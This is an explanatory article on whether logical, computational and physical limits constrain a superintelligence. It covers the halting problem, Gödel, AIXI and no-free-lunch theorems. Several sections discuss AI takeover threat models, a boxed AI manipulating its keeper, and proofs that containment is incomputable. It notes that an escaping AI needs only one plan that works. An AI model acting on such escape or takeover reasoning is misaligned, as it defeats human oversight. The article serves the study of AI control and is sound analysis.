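# Limits on What Intelligent Agents Can Achieve, and What They Imply for Superintelligence Risk

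## What is claimed about the limits of intelligent agents

An intelligent agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. People, companies and chess programs are agents, and so is a thermostat. No agent can know or do everything. Some problems have no general method of solution, some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe, small errors in forecasts of some systems grow until the forecasts are worthless, and physics limits every machine. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn two conclusions from such limits, and reasoning to either one is called an argument from limits. One conclusion is that AI will deliver less than its promoters promise. The other is that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could not overpower humanity.

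### Who argues from limits

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Its builders would need a complete mathematical model of the human mind, and they say nobody can construct one for a system that complex. They conclude that machines will not rule people, hence the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

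*Will AI take over?*, an article in The Conversation, argues from physics that "there is no risk of a runaway AI". Quantum theory rules out exact knowledge of a particle's position and momentum at the same time, so the universe is unpredictable beyond some level of detail. The article claims that a growing intelligence would therefore reach a point where its predictions stopped improving, and that its growth would end there. It gives the example that no AI could outsmart people by planning around accurate long-range weather forecasts. The claim about weather is sound, but it rules out only one of many ways an AI could gain power, and an AI's predictions could become far better than people's before they stopped improving.

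In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) derives upper bounds on intelligent behaviour from a model in which the agent is part of its environment. He suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind, will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but they think there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. They believe trained people already come close to the "irreducible error" in forecasting political events and in persuading people to act against their own interest. This is the error that remains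 for everybody because the events are partly random. If they are right, an AI has little advantage over people who use AI themselves, and controlling it becomes much easier. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor gave two reasons for doubting forecasts of catastrophe: current systems are not on track to general intelligence, and even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have any power in the world.

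In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Limits on agents bear mainly on the second question, because an AI with terrible goals could still lack the means to achieve them.

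### What the terms mean

Capability here means what an agent can bring about in the world, as distinct from how well it reasons. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell reasons well but has little capability. Narayanan and Kapoor instead call the ability to modify one's environment "power", and use "capability" for what an AI system is able to do before anyone gives it that power. They grant that capabilities will rise indefinitely, but not that power will, because they think people can intervene to keep one from leading to the other.

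Superintelligence has a weaker and a stronger sense. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the weaker sense, comparing the AI with large groups of experts instead of single people. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the stronger sense, imagining a being with any amount of intelligence, memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. The stronger sense is useful for studying limits because any limit on such a being also applies to every weaker AI.

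A hard limit holds for every possible agent because logic, mathematics or physics sets it. A practical limit comes from present data, hardware, methods or institutions, and may change. Authors sometimes disagree about whether a limit is hard or practical. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book by arguing that they had shown human-level AI to be impossible in practice, with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. On his reading, they mistook a practical limit for a hard one.

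### Ceilings, headroom and three games

The ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach on it. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains the idea with three games.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe. People already play at the ceiling, so a superintelligence would play no better. People have studied chess for centuries but still play far below the ceiling. The best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. Pinball has a low ceiling for everybody, because each bounce multiplies any small error about where the ball was. After more than a few bounces, no player can predict where the ball will come down. A machine could still win by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball out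 of the most unpredictable parts of the table, which expert players also do, as a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out.

Headroom can therefore be small because the task is easy or because it is hopeless. Heninger and Johnson focus on hopeless tasks, since it is unsurprising that an AI cannot improve on perfect play. They say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample headroom, and they do not claim that most are like pinball.

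The danger from an AI that tried to take control of the future depends partly on how much headroom there is above human skill. If people are near the ceiling in many of the relevant skills, perhaps with narrow AI tools to help them, they would be at no great disadvantage, but if they are far below it in important skills, they would be in serious trouble. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that the disadvantage would be small. In their view, intelligence helps most in work with short time horizons, where detailed prediction is possible, and less in long-range work, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

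AI Impacts thinks this argument suggests a smaller gap in skill than one might expect, but does not show that the gap is close to zero. A long horizon reduces the benefit of each further step in intelligence, but it does not make the best play easy, because good rules of thumb are themselves hard to discover and apply. The Swedish figures also have another explanation, since chief executives may need charisma or some other quality that trades off against test scores.

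### A formal upper bound on intelligence

Each game has its own upper limit, but *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, sets a single upper limit across all tasks. It starts from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

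The simplest example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the guess "one" wins half the time, while "none" and "two" each win a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses "one". If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

The Legg–Hutter score of an agent adds up its results over every such environment:

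$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rule a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
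- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value: the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed "reference machine", a general-purpose computer which the theorist picks in advance.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each further bit of complexity halves it. A 10-bit environment weighs 1/1,024, a 20-bit one about a millionth.
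- $\sum$ means "add up over all of $E$", and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are needed because $E$ is infinite, and infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose them to express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

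A specialized system scores low on this scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, has a very high value in the environment "chess", but chess is complex and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. It scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of observations, the actions that followed them, and the rewards it received.

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It starts by assigning each computable environment $\mu$ a probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of being the one it is in, and it updates these probabilities after every observation. It then weights all possible futures by their probability and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

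Nobody can build AIXI, because finding $K$ requires finding the shortest program that produces a given result. That means checking all the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no program can identify those in every case. Even if $K$ were known, the sum over all possible futures would be far too large to compute. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

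### Why AIXI does not always win

AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones are given more weight. In a particular environment, another agent may well do better, even an unintelligent one.

Legg and Hutter give an example in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks a player "Yes or No?". He gives the player the note if the answer is "Yes" and keeps it if the answer is "No". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says "Yes" every time. In the 13th round, however, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

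Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) generalizes this. It defines an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. Such an environment can be built against any agent, so no agent can get the maximum reward in every environment. Environments that are hell or heaven from the start are also computable, so no agent can score exactly 1 or exactly 0.

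A more damaging result is that the score depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For pure prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, so the choice hardly matters. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts. They constructed a machine that gives a very high prior probability to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as doing so yields more than a small minimum reward. Meanwhile, it sees just what it would see in a normal world, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis. If the fixed policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and miss the rest, AIXI gets a third of the bits right,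 while random guessing would get half right on average.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural. But there is no agreed definition of a natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Bennett starts from their result. He calls claims about AIXI's performance subjective because they depend on the machine that interprets the program, and he presents his own bounds as objective.

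The formula sets a ceiling on intelligence, but nobody knows how far below it humans are, which is a problem for arguments from limits. Legg and Hutter wrote that a human should do well in extremely simple environments, but that performance in complex ones is hard to know because the brain specialises in the information human senses provide. They wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might do better than humans.

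### The limits one by one

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence. They also write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit that would bind it:

- Logic: some questions have no answer that any program or proof can reach.
- Complexity: some problems have answers, but in the worst case the computation takes impossibly long.
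- Ignorance: knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which restricts both prediction and control.
- Real time: experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies run at the world's own pace unless a good enough simulation can replace them.
- Physical manipulation: some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and the rest take time and resources to build.
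- Fundamental physics: there are maximum speeds for signals and for computation, a minimum energy cost for erasing information, and a maximum amount of information that a region of space can hold.

The list omits the resistance of other agents, although rivals who hide their plans and strike back also restrict what an agent can achieve. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to work out from these limits whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They also point out that complexity bounds often concern only the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

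### Laplace's intellect

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a being that all these limits rule out. It would know every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and its intellect would be vast enough to analyse this data. It could then use a single formula to describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atoms, and "nothing would be uncertain" to it, in the future or in the past.

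Heninger and Johnson use Laplace to explain why people might expect a superintelligence to have unlimited power. If the world is as predictable as he suggested, a sufficiently intelligent agent should excel at anything. They write that people often assume this implicitly, but they name nobody who asserts it. The closest example comes from AI Impacts, which describes a type of story in which an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, and the keeper's tone of voice changes slightly in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too subtle for any human to follow, that ends in factories that can kill everyone. The group calls the story ridiculous because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable. It also concedes that few people's worries depend on the story.

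Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most alarmed writers on the subject, do not rely on Laplace's intellect either. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on their book's companion site, they consider what physics allows and conclude that it allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and copy themselves. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would save humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not think an AI would have to be better at everything. They write that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough, since groups of people have often gained a great advantage from fairly small leads in science, technology and planning.

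## Problems that no program can solve

The firmest limits on agents are logical, because no future hardware, data or training method can remove them. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some clearly defined problems have no general method of solution. Later writers variously concluded from these theorems that machines can never match human minds, that no mind could differ in kind from a human one, and that nobody could control a superintelligence.

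### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. It is often easy to tell which, but not always. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It finishes only if such a number exists, and whether one does is a famous and difficult question in mathematics. A program that could tell whether any given program finishes would answer that question. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

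The proof relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. It starts by assuming that the checker exists:

1. Suppose there is a program called Halt. It takes the text of any program and an input for that program. After a finite time it outputs "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Anyone who had Halt could use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Halt to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
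3. If Halt outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halt outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. Halt must output one of its two answers about this very run.
5. If the output is "halts", Contrary loops forever, so Halt was wrong. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops, so Halt was wrong again.
6. Everything in Contrary apart from Halt is ordinary code. So Halt cannot exist.

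A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input. To prove that a question is undecidable, researchers usually show that a program that answered it could be used to build Halt, an impossible program that would determine whether any given program eventually stops.

The theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about many programs and outputs "don't know" for the rest, or a proof about any particular program. Halting is even decidable in principle on a computer with finite memory, because a program that returns to an earlier state of the whole machine will repeat itself forever. But one megabit of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, too many for anyone to go through.

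The "busy beaver" problem illustrates the difference between solving one case and solving all cases. It concerns Turing machines, the simple model of a computer that Turing used in his proof, which have a tape of symbols and a fixed number of internal states. The busy beaver for a given number of states is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. No program can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reported that even the five-state case was open, with about 40 machines still unclassified. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 by proving that the record holder since 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. Undecidability does not put any single case out of reach, but it means that the methods must become more complex without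 limit as the number of states grows.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks a superintelligence almost certainly could not use some exotic machine to solve the halting problem. He relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could do the same calculations given enough time. The thesis is a well-supported but unproven belief about physics. If it is right, no agent can solve the halting problem, however intelligent it is.

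### Gödel's theorem and Rice's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that every consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some true statements unproved. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions (axioms) and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

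Gödel constructed a statement, now called the Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved it, anyone could check the proof mechanically, so the system could also prove that the proof exists, which would contradict the statement. A consistent system therefore has no proof of the sentence, so the sentence is true. Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

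The halting problem leads to the same conclusion. If a system proved every truth about which programs halt, and no falsehoods, a computer could list its proofs one by one until it reached a proof that a given program halts or a proof that it does not. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such system exists.

Gödel's theorem rules out a single system that settles every question of arithmetic. It does not show that any particular ordinary problem is impossible to solve. Mathematicians can always move to a stronger system, for example by adding as an axiom the Gödel sentence that the old system cannot prove, but the stronger system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

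In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to other properties of programs. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and if some programs have it and others don't. Suppose, for example, that somebody had a perfect test for whether a program squares numbers. To find out whether program T halts on input I, they could write a new program that first runs T on I and then squares whatever number the user has entered. The new program squares numbers if T halts on I, and otherwise never outputs anything. The test for squaring would therefore also be a test for halting, which Turing had proved impossible.

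Fox stresses that Rice's theorem does not cover questions about whether one particular program has a given property, or questions about how a program works rather than what it computes. For example, we can decide whether a program has at most 100 states by counting them, and whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. But Fox shows that some questions about how programs work are also undecidable.

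### Do human minds escape the limit?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that these limits apply to machines but not to people. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules, so its possible outputs match the theorems of some formal system. The machine cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Adding the missing sentence to the machine creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas maintained that even a machine with a built-in rule for adding such sentences would leave one out, and that a mind could find it.

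The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. If a person is a machine, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent to see that her Gödel sentence is true, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system can prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the paper came out. People may also be inconsistent. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its Gödel sentence along with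 everything else, and Lucas's argument does not apply to it.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people try to correct once they notice them. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people do not. But someone might hold contradictory beliefs without noticing or drawing conclusions from the contradiction. Lucas later suggested that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Even if they do, the assumption could be false.

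Another philosopher, Paul Benacerraf, also objected that even if the mind is a formal system, it may be so complex that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. Lucas also has his own equivalent of a Gödel sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." He would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, but only other people can consistently assert it.

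The consistency reply seems decisive. At most, Lucas showed that people either are not machines or are machines that cannot establish their own consistency. Even if his argument were sound, it would offer little protection from a superintelligence. He expected machines to outdo human minds in many, perhaps nearly all, respects, and he conceded that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. A machine could fail to assert its Gödel sentence and still be better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

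### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people and machines are subject to the same limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. An AI might have more speed and memory, but people can use technology to increase their own. On this view, no mind could surpass humans in the way that humans surpass other animals.

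It is uncontroversial that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and an eraser could carry out any program by hand. Turing remarked in 1948 that such a person is in effect a universal machine. But carrying out a program doesn't require understanding it, so a clerk could spend centuries working through a superintelligence's program line by line without learning what the superintelligence was planning.

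In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers an argument of this type without naming Deutsch. The argument is that a human and an AI can compute the same things, so a human must be able to think whatever an AI can think. Gwern replies that this holds only for idealized machines with unlimited time and memory. An ant might in principle make sense of human civilization if it had billions of years and a galaxy's worth of notebooks, but no real ant has either. Even then, the understanding would be in the notebooks more than in the ant. It is also unclear how an ant would come to make good use of notebooks.

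Deutsch could use that last question in his defense, because people do know how to use notebooks, and that may be exactly what separates a universal explainer from an ant. So Gwern's comparison does not refute the claim that people could eventually understand anything, but it does show why the claim is little comfort. An agent's capability depends on what it can do in the time available, and people who needed a century to understand an AI's plan would understand it too late to respond. Deutsch grants that machines could differ from people in speed and memory, and those differences may be enough to decide a conflict.

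### The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that we should fear superintelligence more, whereas most arguments from limits conclude that we should fear it less. In their setup, people who want to let an AI act only when it is safe need a program, Harm. It takes the AI's program R and its input D, which describes the state of the world, and outputs whether running R on D would harm humans. A second program, Control, blocks R if the answer is "yes" and lets it run if it is "no".

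The proof that Harm cannot exist is a reduction to the halting problem:

1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step hurts nobody. When T has finished, HaltHarm carries out an explicit procedure that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful procedure only if T halts on I. It is therefore harmful if T halts, and harmless if T runs forever.
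5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any Turing machine, and that its input could include anything a Turing machine can run. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, announced the result as *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

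This limit is a more serious problem for human overseers than for the AI. A superintelligence also could not decide, for every program it might write, whether that program would serve its goals. But an overseer who wants a guarantee has to be right about everything the AI might do, while an AI that wants to escape needs only one plan that works.

Alfonseca and colleagues claim less in the body of their paper than its title suggests. They accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that could at best be made arbitrarily small but not zero. They point out that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use smartphones every day. They doubt that a superintelligence would deserve the same confidence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle this.

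The proof also relies on a very demanding definition of containment, in which the control program must both stop everything harmful and allow everything harmless. It does not rule out a cautious program that stops everything harmful and some harmless things. The simplest such program blocks everything, which is perfectly safe but useless. The theorem does not address the practical question of how much useful work a cautious program could allow.

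### Checking one program instead of all of them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, is the best-known critique. It mainly argues that engineers need to check only the particular program they plan to run, not arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Programmers have also proved mathematically that a much more complex program, an operating system, does what its specification requires.

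Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence, they argued, would use a fully general programming language and take in the state of the whole world. But programmers also write operating systems in fully general languages. On the ability to run any program, CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. People could in principle carry out any program by hand, but that does not make them unpredictable in principle.

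CSER is right that undecidability over all programs does not rule out verifying a program designed to be checked. It is much less clear that anyone can build a superintelligence this way, though there are several proposals for how to start.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proved that no general procedure can verify that an agent always follows a given set of rules, a theorem similar to the one about Harm. He noted that a proof by hand for one agent remains possible but would be laborious, because developers would have to repeat it after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns it would have to cover every possible history of inputs. He thought it would be easier to use a filter, a small program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it breaks the rules. The filter needs to be verified only once, however much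 the agent learns.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues developed a similar idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), published in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They would build AI systems only from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that keep them safe. An ordinary neural network suits this approach because it performs a fixed number of operations and always halts. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs, though this would usually take impossibly long. Attaching a "judge" program that replaces every unacceptable output with a harmless one takes less computation. The guarantee can fail if somebody runs the network in a loop, as an agent that decides for itself when to stop. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to reach a final state after a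 limited number of steps.

The newest reply is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He agrees that people can check one fixed, finite system, at least in principle, but objects that an advanced AI would not stay fixed. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that no program can determine, for every version, whether the next step preserves its safety status. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

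That inference goes too far. The theorem assumes a modification rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers could choose a rule that never does so, for example by requiring every new version to send its outputs through the same verified filter. Such a system could keep changing forever while the filter's guarantee held. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that handing the checking to a second AI doesn't help, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI would need a supervisor of its own. This is a real difficulty if the supervisor has to work out by itself what the other system will do, but less of one if the AI has to supply a proof that its next version is safe, because a short and simple program can check a proof that only a far more capable system could have found.

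Stating what the proof should establish is therefore a bigger obstacle to verifying an advanced AI than undecidability. Melo and colleagues admit that the hard part of their design is writing the judge, because it has to capture human values. Jilk adds that a filter checks actions, while people care about consequences, which depend on the physical world and which nobody can fully predict. CSER warns that complex programs may have unintended effects even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

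### Other impossibility results

The containment theorem is one of many impossibility results. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty that they consider relevant to AI and group them by five obstacles. Deduction cannot reach every truth, induction from limited data leaves too many possible general rules, some systems are indistinguishable from the outside, some goals conflict, and some problems take too long to compute. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

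Their table also records how firm each result is. They list Rice's theorem and the containment theorem as proved, and the claim that nobody can fully explain an advanced AI's decisions as unproved. They qualify the proof that AI is uncontrollable with the words "under degenerate conditions". They warn that some theorems don't apply widely because they are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions. A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. CSER's point applies here too, since a system that raises some unanswerable questions may still be predictable in the respects that matter.

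In December 2025, Ganguly, in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combined Gödel's theorem with chaos, the exponential growth of small errors in some systems. In such a system a forecast stays useful only up to a horizon:

$$T(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in the starting measurement, $\delta$ is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, and $C$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is 1 per day, $C$ is 1, and the tolerable error is a thousand times the starting error, the horizon is about seven days. Ganguly argues that an agent cannot calculate its own horizon for every chaotic environment, because it would have to show that its predictions stay accurate from every possible starting point. He connects this task to the halting problem and to a system's inability to prove its own consistency.

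The conclusion is plausible, because an environment can contain a computer that runs an arbitrary program. But Ganguly only sketches a proof. He says that the question "relates to" halting without constructing a reduction like the one for HaltHarm, and he claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos. An agent that knows the four quantities in his formula for a particular system can still calculate a limit on how far ahead it can predict. One that doesn't know them can compare its past forecasts with what happened, as weather services do. The paper adds a reason to distrust any agent that claims to know how far ahead it can predict in every situation. This applies equally to people and machines, so it gives neither an advantage.

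## No free lunch theorems and general intelligence

Gödel and Turing found particular questions that no program can settle, whereas the no free lunch theorems are about whole methods of learning and searching. They show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average. The name refers to the fact that a method's success on some problems is offset by failure on others. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, about learning from examples, in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search in 1997. Several writers have concluded from the theorems, or from a looser idea behind them, that no intelligence can be general and that superintelligence is therefore impossible or unlikely.

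### A case with eight functions

A function assigns the value 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. There are eight such functions, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the values at A and B and has to predict the value at C.

| Values at A and B | Functions that still fit | Value at C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 0 or 1 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0 or 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 0 or 1 |

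A learner that always predicts that C will equal B is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A learner that always predicts that C will differ from B is right for the other four functions. Every learner, however clever, is right for exactly four of the eight, because two functions fit any values it sees for A and B, and its prediction is right for one of them and wrong for the other.

Search works the same way. Suppose the task is to find a point with the value 1 in as few looks as possible. The first look succeeds for four of the eight functions, the second for two more, and the third for one more. The remaining function, 000, has no point with the value 1. These counts are the same whatever order the searcher looks in, even if it chooses each point based on the values it has already seen.

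Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, draws some strange consequences for larger problems. An algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a landscape by walking uphill does as well, on average over all possible landscapes, as one that walks downhill. Similarly, a scientist who tests several learning methods on held-out data and picks the worst does as well, on average over all possible problems, as one who picks the best.

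All this depends on which problems are included in the average. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the result holds for search over a finite set of functions. Every function in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling a function's values among the points must always produce a function in the set. The eight functions meet this condition, but the four that never fall from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111) do not, because shuffling 001 can give 100, which is not one of the four. Among those four, a searcher who starts at C finds a 1 on the first look in three cases, while a searcher who starts at A does so in only one case. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*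 (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold except in a few extreme cases.

### The argument that all intelligence is specialized

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

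Chollet appeals to the no free lunch theorem to argue that "general" intelligence does not exist. No algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. If a mind depends this much on its body, upbringing and surroundings, then improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more.

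The writer Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he describes intelligence as a bundle of abilities that nobody can rank on one scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly thinks the engineer's maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension" applies to minds, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies above humans.

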